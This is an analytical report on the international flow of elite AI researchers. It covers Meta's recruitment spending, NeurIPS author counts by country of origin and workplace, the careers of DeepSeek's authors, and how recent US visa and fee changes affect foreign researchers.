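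Stronger non-competes would be a poor remedy, because they would protect the companies that already employ most of the experienced people. Despite its non-competes, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, according to Zeki. The clauses may have discouraged some people from joining.

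### What Meta got for its money

Meta's hiring drive is the most expensive attempt so far to buy a frontier team. Its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, had disappointed developers. That June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Some came as a group, such as Lucas Beyer and two colleagues from OpenAI's Zurich office. The study of Wall Street analysts suggests that hiring groups works better, since stars who moved with colleagues kept up their performance.

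The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Meta announced the group. The model was far better than Llama 4 and came close to the leading models on many tests, though Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and long agentic tasks. Meta's spending had evidently made it competitive again, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still ahead by late 2026.

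It is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from the recruits, because Meta already had hundreds of people with experience of training large models and was spending heavily on chips at the same time. A company with the recruits but without the chips would almost certainly have done worse. DeepSeek had also come close to the frontier with R1 without hiring stars, although it had more time to train its staff.

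Several of Meta's recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Andrew Tulloch stayed for about 11 months. If many of the others leave after a similar time, Meta will have to pay for the same experience again unless its remaining staff have learned enough from them first.

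## Moves between countries

Some researchers who change employers also change countries. Governments tend to care more about these moves than about moves between companies in the same country. The United States still benefits from a researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI in California, but it may not if the researcher leaves for Tencent.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies of where NeurIPS conference authors took their first degrees and where they now work. They treat the country of the first degree as a person's country of origin. This is fairly easy to find out but is not the same as citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American.

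The retention rate is easy to confuse with the stay rate. The retention rate is the share of people from a country who work there. The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates of a country's universities who still live there after a given number of years. America's retention rate could be 90 percent even if every foreign student went home after graduating.

### Three counts of the same conference

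For the first count, MacroPolo randomly picked 175 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 conference and traced their 675 authors. According to its report *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), American institutions employed nearly 60 percent of them, about six times as many as Chinese institutions did. Yet China was the largest country of origin. Of the authors who earned their first degrees in China, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent in China. Among those who had also done graduate study in the United States, 88 percent had stayed and 10 percent had returned to China.

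MacroPolo's second count, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered 867 authors from the 2022 conference. It found that 47 percent of authors had a first degree from China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Authors had also become less mobile, with 42 percent working outside their country of origin, 13 percentage points fewer than in 2019.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, took over the series. Their edition, published in September 2026, is much larger, covering 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. They used career histories that researchers had entered themselves on OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS receives papers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools helped to process the histories, and people checked the results.

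The table puts the counts together. The MacroPolo figures for where people work are those given by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Share of authors | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025, Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
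| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |

The two columns for 2022 differ evidently because Carnegie rebuilt the sample for that year. Its 2022 figures include 1,460 people with Chinese first degrees, according to 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026) ("Top AI talent chooses China more than America; Korea fourth"), a Korean newspaper report with the study's detailed counts. That is more than MacroPolo's whole sample. The differences are within the 7-percentage-point margin of error that MacroPolo gave for its own estimates, and China overtakes the United States whichever 2022 column is used as the starting point.

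Carnegie's 2025 sample has a different weakness. It is not random, because it includes only people whose full careers could be traced, and Chinese-trained authors may fill in their profiles more or less completely than others do. The Economist's 2026 analysis is a useful check because it used a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that about 37 percent of authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, and that half had started out in China. China's lead in that sample is slightly smaller than in Carnegie's.

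### Gaining people while losing share

Carnegie also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. That seems hard to square with China's lead until one sees how the numbers fit together. For any country,

people working there = people who originated there − those who left + those who arrived

| | First degree there | Left | Arrived | Working there |
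|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,369 | 155 | 2,300 | 3,514 |
| China | 5,903 | 1,847 | 118 | 4,174 |

The counts come from 헤럴드경제, except for 1,369, which is calculated from the other numbers in its row. China lost about twelve times as many people as the United States did, but still ended up with more because it started with over four times as many.

The net gain built up over many years, not just during 2025. Some of the 2,300 arrivals came to America for graduate school twenty years ago. The figure compares two facts about the people who had papers at the 2025 conference and doesn't show when they moved.

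China's share of authors grew about equally because a larger share of authors had Chinese first degrees and because more of those graduates worked in China. In 2022, 46.3 percent of authors had a Chinese first degree and 56.6 percent of those worked in China, making up 26.2 percent of all authors. By 2025 the two figures had risen to 57.4 and 68.7 percent, and the group made up 39.4 percent of all authors. If the share working in China had stayed at 56.6 percent, the group would have made up 32.5 percent. The larger share of authors with Chinese first degrees therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 13-point rise, and the larger share of them working in China accounts for about 7.

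The second part determined which country came first. The share of Chinese-origin authors who work in the United States fell from 31.8 to 21.2 percent. If Chinese graduates had worked in each country in the same proportions in 2025 as in 2022, about 40 percent of all authors would work in the United States and 34 percent in China.

The United States probably has more elite Chinese researchers than ever, although it attracts a smaller share of this fast-growing group. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60 percent, despite the country's smaller share of the conference, and the number working in China more than tripled. The number of Chinese-origin authors in the United States would have grown by about 80 percent.

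They make up a little over a third of the authors who work at American organisations. Carnegie says this share rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, from about 32 to 36 percent based on its counts. This finding is less secure than the others because it depends on which 2022 figure is used. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, put the 2022 share at 38 percent, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. Compared with that figure, the share fell slightly.

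### What the ratio of 30 to 1 compares

In its most quoted finding, Carnegie's study found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. About 1,250 of the 5,903 researchers in the sample (21.2 percent) were of Chinese origin and in the United States, which implies that about 42 were of American origin and in China.

Some news reports turned this into a rate of return. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one "made the reverse move from the United States to China". The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reprinting a New York Times story, said that one in China had "made the opposite journey", which may or may not mean a rate of return. Readers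 who take the figure as a rate of return will conclude that only about 3 percent of Chinese researchers go home.

The ratio can't show how many people return home, because it leaves out nearly all of them. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI. By Carnegie's definitions, he originated and works in China, as does someone who never left. Some of the 42 "Americans" in China may be Chinese citizens who took their first degree in the United States and then returned.

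China's retention rate of 69 percent has the same limitation. It counts both people who never left and people who left and returned, so a rise could come from either group. The difference matters to a government because someone who returns from an American company may bring tacit knowledge that someone who never left has to learn at home.

### Europe, India, South Korea and Singapore

Europe gained slightly more authors than it lost in Carnegie's sample, which counts Britain separately. About 660 authors took their first degree in Europe, and 706 work there. Europe's retention rate is only 60 percent, against 89 percent for the United States, so roughly 260 of the 660 left, while about 310 authors came from elsewhere.

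The larger problem is that Europe produces a small and shrinking share of these researchers, 6.4 percent in 2025, down from 7.2 percent in 2022. ETH Zurich and Oxford have both dropped out of Carnegie's ranking of top institutions. Britain had 312 of the authors, or 3 percent. If Europe kept all its own graduates and still attracted as many foreigners as it does now, its share would rise only from about 7 to 9 percent.

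India's share of authors by origin fell from 6.2 to 4.0 percent. The number of Indian-origin authors probably also grew, by about 40 percent if authors increased in line with papers. Nearly all of them worked abroad in 2019, but MacroPolo found that one-fifth had stayed in India by 2022. Few of those in India lead the research. The Economist lists 28 papers with lead authors from India, compared with 2,152 from China and 1,810 from the United States.

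South Korea keeps 77 percent of its graduates, the second-highest rate in the study, and its leading technical university, KAIST, rose from 15th to third among institutions. But very few foreigners come to work there. About 590 authors took their first degree in South Korea and 487 work there, only about 35 of whom came from elsewhere. South Korea is therefore a net exporter of talent despite its high retention rate.

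Singapore had 271 of the authors. Its two main universities rose from 25th and 29th place to 13th and 16th. It also had 157 lead authors in The Economist's list. Singapore has about six million people, so that is roughly five times as many per head as in the United States.

### How many go back

Measuring how many Chinese researchers leave the United States requires following people who are already there over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three elsewhere.

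Thirteen departures in six years is about 2.3 percent a year, if the same share left each year. The leading AI companies lose between 11 and 20 percent of their staff a year, judging by SignalFire's figures, so these researchers changed country far less often than researchers change employer. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

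With only 100 people in the sample, a true rate of return to China anywhere between about 5 and 18 percent could easily produce ten returns. Sheehan and Zhuang also chose their sample by where an institution has its headquarters, so a researcher who moved to an American company's Beijing office might count as having remained. Their 100 people had all settled in America by 2019, so the sample offers little evidence about students who arrived in 2023 and none about those who decided not to come.

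The Economist found a higher rate of return using a different method. Among Chinese-origin authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. This measure includes people who went home as soon as they graduated and people who studied outside the United States. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas gave KrASIA a similar estimate of about 30 percent for the AI researchers around the student, but one person's acquaintances are not a representative sample.

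Part of the difference may come from who still publishes. Suppose that out of 100 Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees, 84 stay abroad and 16 go home. If half of those who stay join companies that don't let them publish, and everyone who goes home keeps publishing, the conference will include 42 who stayed and 16 who returned. The return rate will look like 28 percent instead of 16. This example is hypothetical, and the real distortion is probably smaller, but it overstates returns every year and grows as American companies become more secretive.

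### The careers of DeepSeek's researchers

In a Hoover Institution study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found usable career histories for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent were in China at the time of the study.

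The first figure shows how much a Chinese company can achieve with people who trained in China, but it is lower than some accounts suggest. *Why China is winning in tech*, from Brookings, describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". The Economist claims more narrowly that no core contributor to R1 had a foreign degree. That claim and Hoover's figure could both be true, because R1's core team was a small part of the 356 and a person can work or visit abroad without taking a degree there. Only ten of the 31 people who were authors on all seven papers had careers wholly in China.

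The share could be from 41 to 65 percent, depending on how many of the 85 people without usable histories stayed in China throughout.

The 70.3 percent figure is much easier to misuse, because nearly everyone who works for DeepSeek works in China. People who stayed in America therefore had almost no chance of entering the sample. Hoover still treats the figure as evidence that American institutions fail to keep the people they train, and notes that most of the 13 authors who had spent five or more years in the United States went back.

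DeepSeek's staff list cannot show what share of Chinese researchers who study in America return home. Suppose 1,000 go, and DeepSeek hires 50 of those who come back. All 50 are returnees whether 100 of the 1,000 came back or 900, so the list would look the same at a return rate of 10 percent or 90 percent. The actual share of returnees among DeepSeek's American-trained recruits is below 100 percent, presumably because some authors were visitors or have since left.

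When Meta set up its superintelligence group in 2025, a leaked list described half of the researchers as being from China, according to The Economist. Relying on that list alone would also be a mistake, because it leaves out Chinese researchers who went home and so makes it look as if none do.

Hoover's study shows which returnees ended up at DeepSeek. The 80 DeepSeek authors who had ever had an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. Citations accumulate over a career, so part of that lead may reflect age. Even so, it suggests that the returnees matter more to DeepSeek than their number implies.

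### Why researchers stay or return

Early-career researchers who had recently moved from America to China, or had gone back and forth, told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed, on balance, the drawbacks of working in China. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained about long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies.

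Pay is less of an obstacle to working in China than it was. Damien Ma, quoted in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), described pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. That may be true of ordinary research jobs, but not of packages like Meta's largest offers.

The biggest change is that a researcher no longer has to leave China to work on leading models. Sheehan told KrASIA that China had very few such opportunities five or ten years ago and has many now. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance agreed. The student had also considered working for an American company in Beijing, but had heard a rumour that staff there could not use the same cloud services as their colleagues in America. The student reasoned that, if this was true, it made more sense to join a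 Chinese company.

American policy has pushed in the same direction. Sheehan and Zhuang mention long delays in renewing visas, indictments of Chinese researchers that later collapsed, and customs searches of researchers' devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. A student at the University of Florida told KrASIA that the atmosphere had become tense, but was thinking of applying for permanent residency and a job with an American defence company.

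These interviews are with a few dozen people at most, and people who have just moved country have reasons to describe the move as a good one. But their accounts fit the numbers fairly well. Someone with a professorship, a mortgage and children at school in California is unlikely to leave because of a bad experience at the airport, which may be why 87 of the 100 stayed. A 22-year-old in Beijing choosing a graduate school has much less to give up by staying at home. The Economist found that three-fifths of the 2025 authors were continuing their studies in China after their first degree there.

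Jobs and pay have not brought many foreigners to China. Carnegie's sample includes 118 arrivals in China, who make up less than 3 percent of the authors working there. In the United States, arrivals make up 65 percent. According to The Straits Times, China introduced a visa for scientists and new research grants in the past two years. These measures are too recent for the 2025 count to be a fair test of them.

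### What the conference misses

These comparisons depend on NeurIPS authors being a reasonable stand-in for elite researchers, and that group of authors has changed since 2019. The conference accepts about four times as many papers as it did then. It still rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, so it hasn't simply lowered its standards, but the field submitting papers is much bigger and younger. Students also count as much as anyone else. This affects comparisons between countries because 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West, according to the data company Digital Science.

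China's share is smaller among MacroPolo's narrower elite, the top 2 percent or so of the field whose papers earned an oral presentation. Zhang (2025) reports that in 2022 only 12 percent of this group worked in China and 26 percent had a first degree from there, compared with 28 and 47 percent of authors in general. In 2019, 65 percent of the group worked in the United States. The trend is similar, though. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did only about 9 percent of the most elite work at the 2018 conference, and at the 2025 conference a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers.

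Secrecy is a more serious problem for samples drawn from NeurIPS papers. Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, as The Economist points out, and Chinese companies publish more openly, while many of America's best researchers work in companies that keep their results unpublished. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, by Miserocchi and colleagues (2026), used data on 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI talent to leading technology companies between 2005 and 2020. Researchers who published at AI conferences were more likely to move, so people in a NeurIPS sample may disappear from later ones after joining companies that publish less.

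China's lead of 7 percentage points is too small to settle which country has more elite researchers, because the count leaves out people who don't publish. If Carnegie's shares hold for all 25,677 authors, about 10,400 of them work in China and 8,800 in the United States, so another 1,650 or so American-based researchers would close the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have that many people between them who work on models and don't publish, although some of those are systems engineers who never wrote conference papers, and Chinese companies have unpublished staff too. China's gain of 13 points in three years is harder to explain this way, because the number of unpublished researchers at American companies would have had to grow by several thousand in that time.

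The ranking of institutions is even less reliable. In Carnegie's list, Google fell from first place in 2022 to seventh in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta dropped out of the top ten. But Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who analysed every accepted paper from the same conference for the data project AI World, ranked Google second, behind Tsinghua. Much of Google's fall evidently depends on the method used to sample authors and divide credit.

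Systems engineers hardly appear in these counts, and no comparable survey shows how many of them work in each country or where they came from. A country could lose many of them without its NeurIPS share changing.

Broader counts don't fill the gap, because they conflict on whether China or the United States has more AI researchers. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) ("US media: nearly 60 percent of top AI talent took first degrees in China, and 41 percent end up working there"). *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) cites another report that counted 52,000 in China in 2024 but described China as still catching up with the United States. The two counts must use very different definitions of an AI researcher, at least for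 Americans.

The next NeurIPS count may be harder to interpret. In March 2026 the conference published a rule that would have barred papers from any institution under American sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main association of scientists and engineers, responded that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and stop recognising papers from the 2026 conference (*Statement*, 2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that the organisers reversed the rule the same week, and NeurIPS apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. If many Chinese researchers send their papers elsewhere despite the reversal, China's share will fall even if none of them has moved abroad.

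The counts have also barely begun to reflect the recent American visa restrictions and cuts in research funding, as IANS notes, because many authors at the 2025 conference chose where to study years earlier.

### Talent counts and national capability

China has the most NeurIPS authors, but its best companies are some months behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. South Korea has the third-ranked institution in Carnegie's list but no company level with the leaders. American companies have far better access to advanced chips, and an author who can't get computing time contributes less. The few hundred people who can lead part of a frontier training run are also too few to make much difference to a count of 25,677.

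The counts are better evidence of whom companies can hire in the next few years. A Chinese company can now recruit from a very large group of capable young researchers without persuading anyone to return from abroad, and DeepSeek shows that such researchers can do frontier work when they have chips and good supervision. For China, then, keeping researchers from leaving matters more than bringing them back.

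MacroPolo calculated from its 2019 figures that if every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States returned to China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top researchers and China would more than double its own. On Carnegie's 2025 figures, the United States would lose about 36 percent, and China's number would grow by only 30 percent. The United States has therefore become more dependent on these researchers, while China has come to need them less.

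That calculation gives every researcher equal weight, although some plainly matter more than others. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang, whose company now makes some of the best models in China. His return from Pittsburgh lowered America's figure only from 88 to 87.

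## American visas, step by step

A foreign researcher can leave the United States freely, as Yang Zhilin did when he moved from Pittsburgh to Beijing, but needs the government's permission to stay at every stage, from the student visa to permanent residence. Even so, three-quarters of the international students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the country in 2023, according to *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien works for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, but this figure comes from government statistics.

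Those people graduated under older rules. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has changed, or proposed to change, nearly every step of the route.

### One student's route

Suppose a woman born in India starts a doctorate in computer science at an American university in autumn 2026. She enters on an F-1 student visa, which has no yearly cap. However, Proclamation 10043, issued in 2020, bars some Chinese graduate students with ties to their country's military. Until this year, students could stay as long as they were enrolled. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs most of the immigration system, finalized a rule that limits them to four years unless the government approves more (Ma and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work*).

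The median computer science doctorate takes 5.7 years, so she will probably finish in the first half of 2032, more than a year after her four years run out. Most doctoral students will have to ask for an extension in the middle of their research. If officials routinely grant extensions, the rule will mainly give students more paperwork and worry, but a refusal in year four would waste most of a student's training.

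After graduating, she can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign graduates take jobs related to their degree while still on a student visa. Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can add two more years. OPT has no cap and no lottery. A university official recommends the student, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles applications, issues a work permit. More college-educated professionals join the American workforce each year through OPT than through any work visa, according to O'Brien.

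To stay longer, she will usually need an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. It lasts three years, and her employer can renew it for three more. Congress allows companies 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Her employer enters her in a draw in March, and if she is selected, she can start work on the visa in October.

Until 2026 every entry had the same chance. DHS (2025) replaced this with a weighted draw that gives better-paid jobs more entries. The government divides the pay for each occupation in each area into four levels, and a job gets one entry at the bottom level and four at the top. The table uses odds that the law firm Akin Gump estimated before the first weighted draw, as reported in Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*. The bottom level's chance is 15 percent, a quarter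 of the top level's. The last column shows the chance of winning at least once in three years, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance in one draw and is assumed to stay the same.

| Wage level | Entries | Chance in one draw | Chance in three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| II | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 61% | 94% |

OpenAI and Anthropic pay far more than the top level requires, so the new draw helps them. Under the old one, their recruits had no better chance than a junior programmer at an outsourcing company. The losers include start-ups that pay low salaries and make up the difference in shares. The table also shows that someone who can enter three draws has a much better chance than someone who can enter only one, which is why the three years of OPT matter so much.

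The last step is a green card, which gives permanent residence. Her employer normally has to advertise the job and satisfy the Labor Department that no qualified American is available, which often takes more than a year. Then she joins a queue. The law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and limits any one country to about 7 percent of them. In EB-2, the category for people with advanced degrees, that is roughly 2,800 for India, plus any that applicants from other countries leave unused. The limit applies by country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Delhi waits in the Indian queue.

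In October 2025, according to the State Department's monthly bulletin, EB-2 green cards were available to Indian-born applicants who had joined the queue by spring 2013 and Chinese-born applicants who had joined by spring 2021. Applicants from most other countries had waited about two years. If the Indian student joins in 2034 and waits only as long as the Indian-born applicants now at the front, she will get her green card in about 2046, twenty years after she started her doctorate. Her wait could well be longer, because more people have joined the queue since they did.

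She can keep working while she waits, because the law lets employers extend an H-1B beyond six years for people stuck in the queue. If she does, she would count as a stayer in O'Brien's figure. But the queue makes it riskier for her to change jobs or found a company. A worker who loses an H-1B job has had 60 days to find another sponsor, and the administration has proposed abolishing this grace period, according to *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), IANS's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. The administration has also begun to treat applying for a green card from inside the country as a favour, and leaving to apply at a consulate as the normal route.

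### Side routes for exceptional researchers

A researcher with a strong record can avoid much of this with an O-1, a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no cap or lottery. Applicants who have not won a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. A well-paid researcher who has published at NeurIPS and reviewed papers for it can often make a good case, though officials also judge the record as a whole.

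Systems engineers may find it harder to qualify. Their pay and role may count, but they often have no papers, and their employer may want to keep their most original work secret. The criteria also suit people who are already well known. A 26-year-old who has just finished a doctorate may do better work than an established professor and still have less evidence to show an immigration officer.

EB-1A is the green card for much the same kind of person, who can apply without an employer. Its queue is much shorter than EB-2's. In October 2025 it was reaching Indian-born applicants who had joined in early 2022 and Chinese-born ones who had joined in late 2022, and people from most other countries had no wait. Applicants can keep their original date when they move from one queue to the other. If the Indian researcher joins the EB-2 queue in 2034 and qualifies for EB-1A in 2037, her 2034 date counts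 in the shorter queue, and she might get her card within a year or so instead of in 2046.

A national interest waiver is easier to get than an EB-1A but less useful. It waives the job offer and the Labor Department's test for people whose work has national importance and who are well placed to carry it out. They still have to wait in the EB-2 queue, so the waiver saves someone born in India perhaps a year or two of process but doesn't shorten the twelve-year wait.

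Universities, and non-profit and government research organisations, are exempt from the H-1B cap, so they can hire a foreign researcher at any time of year without entering the draw. But someone who later moves from a university to a company normally has to go through the draw. Some states have begun to restrict use of the exemption. In January 2026 the governor of Texas told public universities not to sponsor new H-1B workers without the state workforce commission's written permission, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*.

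### The fees and their legal status

Employers used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for an H-1B worker (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 fee for each new H-1B worker, and it took effect two days later. A month after that, USCIS confirmed that the fee applied mainly to people outside the country. An employer did not have to pay it for a student already in the United States who could change status there. The proclamation allowed exceptions in the national interest, but USCIS said they would be "extraordinarily rare".

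Judges have disagreed about whether a president can impose such a fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it, citing the president's broad power to restrict who enters the country. On 8 June 2026 Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, sided with 20 states and struck the fee down, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. An appeals court in Boston refused on 24 July to put his ruling on hold, because the administration had not shown that it was likely to win its appeal.

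On 18 September, Trump renewed the proclamation for another year anyway. A judge in California then threw out the policies that agencies had used to collect the fee, because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. So employers do not currently have to pay it. But the appeal continues, and if the government wins, the renewed proclamation would let it charge the fee again.

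In August 2026, DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265, nearly the same amount as the proclamation's. Employers would pay it for everyone selected in the draw, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. That includes graduates already in the United States, who are exempt under the proclamation. Universities would mostly be exempt from the new fee, but the proclamation's fee applies when they hire from abroad.

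DHS published this fee as a draft and invited comments, which avoids the procedural mistake made with the first fee. It is harder to say whether the fee is really a tax. The department plans to use the money to help fund the immigration system (Stoddard, 2026, *Trump administration proposes over $103K fee for new H-1B worker visas*). It may be trying to fit the fee within the law that lets it recover the costs of its services.

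In October DHS proposed fees for OPT as well. A university would pay $70,000 when it first recommended a student and $30,000 for each later recommendation, so three years of OPT would cost $100,000. The total would apparently be $130,000 for a student who had also used OPT for an internship before graduating. The comment period ended on 9 November, and DHS still has to consider the comments and issue a final rule before it can charge the fees.

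| Measure | Graduates already in the US | University hires from abroad | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Mostly exempt | Covered | Renewed to September 2027, but courts have blocked it |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Covered if selected in the draw | Mostly exempt | Proposed August 2026 |
| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | Covered | Not affected | Proposed October 2026 |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Covers them while they study | Not affected | Final since July 2026 |
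| Draw weighted by pay | Covered | Exempt | In force since February 2026 |

The administration has also taken smaller steps. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed raising the minimum pay for entry-level H-1B jobs from about the 17th percentile of local pay for comparable work to the 34th. In September Trump ordered agencies to examine applications more closely when the employer had laid off staff. The order could affect companies such as Meta that have cut AI jobs, although the law does not bar such employers from hiring H-1B workers.

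### The government's reasons and the replies

The administration justifies the fees mainly as a way to protect American workers and stop fraud. Trump's proclamation accused employers of using the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper and less skilled foreigners. The announcement of the OPT fees, *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), says DHS investigators have found schools, employers and students abusing OPT. Some students worked at doubtful worksites, and others took part in "pay-to-stay" schemes, paying for a student's immigration status. DHS argues that universities would choose more carefully whom to recommend if each recommendation cost $70,000.

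The complaint about cheap labour has some basis. Foreign students and their employers generally pay no Social Security or Medicare tax during the student's first five calendar years in the country, which makes a recent master's graduate on OPT somewhat cheaper to employ than an equally paid American. But the exemption has usually run out for someone who came for a 5.7-year doctorate. The exemption is a reason to tax those jobs like any others, but a weak reason to impose a $70,000 fee on people who no longer benefit from it.

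The administration also has some evidence that its H-1B policy is working. Large outsourcing companies entered 2,055 people in the 2026 draw, down from 24,946, and the share of entries from people with American advanced degrees rose from 45 to 66 percent. The draw seems to have shifted towards the better-paid, better-educated workers the administration says it wants. But the fee and the weighted draw came within six months of each other, so it isn't clear from these figures which of them caused the shift.

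There is much less evidence that Americans have benefited. The law firm's newsletter reports that unemployment among recent graduates fell only from 5.8 to 5.7 percent between September 2025 and June 2026, while the share working in jobs that don't need a degree rose slightly. These figures are weak evidence against the policy, though, because the cap is only 85,000 visas a year in a workforce of about 170 million, and a real benefit to programmers could easily be too small to show up in a national average.

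The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, accepts that OPT has a fraud problem. But its formal response, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), argues that a flat fee would mostly punish students, schools and employers who have done nothing wrong, and that DHS would not spend the money on catching those who commit fraud. It also argues that the law lets DHS recover only the cost of its services, and that DHS took the size of the fee from the H-1B instead of working out what OPT costs to run.

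The fee would probably reduce fraud, since a sham school could hardly afford it, but most honest users could not afford it either. Shen notes that cutting participation in OPT is one of the rule's stated aims, and Joseph Edlow told the Senate in May 2025, as Trump's nominee to run USCIS, that he would end OPT (Reason (2025)). O'Brien expects fees of this size to "essentially destroy" the programme. This is an opponent's forecast, but it is fairly close to what Edlow promised.

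### Who can pay, and who has to be found first

The two H-1B fees are a minor problem for the established researchers whom OpenAI and Meta compete over. A $100,000 fee, about a month's pay for the average Anthropic employee, would not stop a frontier AI company from hiring somebody it badly wanted. The company could also avoid both fees by using an O-1 visa.

Few other employers paid the $100,000 fee. USCIS approved a little over 700 petitions with the fee in the proclamation's first year, less than 1 percent of the number of visas under the cap. Universities seem to have almost entirely stopped using this route to hire from abroad. In the fee's first eight months, employers exempt from the cap filed 91 percent fewer new petitions for workers who would collect their visas at a consulate, according to IANS. Some of these employers may have used other visas or waited for the courts to rule,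 so the share of researchers lost is probably below 91 percent.

The OPT fees would affect people much earlier in their careers. DHS says students should have to "justify their worth to employers", which suggests that it expects companies to pay. Anthropic could easily do so for a graduate it had already chosen, but a start-up with six employees might not be able to. Neither company can tell which of this year's new doctoral students will be worth the money in 2032.

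Suppose that one in 50 foreign graduates who use OPT becomes an elite researcher, and that nobody can tell which one at graduation. To keep that person, universities or employers would have to pay for all 50, at a total cost of

50 × $100,000 = $5 million

The real proportion is unknown. Employers can tell something about a graduate's promise, so they would pay only for the most promising. They would save money but lose some future stars. The earlier the charge comes, the worse their guesses will be.

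Prizewinners' careers suggest that many stars do start this way. O'Brien cites a count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that 47 percent of recent American winners of major science and technology awards were born abroad. Two-thirds of those immigrants, or almost a third of all the winners, first came as students. The count covers only winners, so it can't show how many students a country has to admit to get one. AI companies may depend on immigrants even more. Neufeld (2025), also of the Institute for Progress, reports that immigrants founded 60 percent of the top American AI start-ups.

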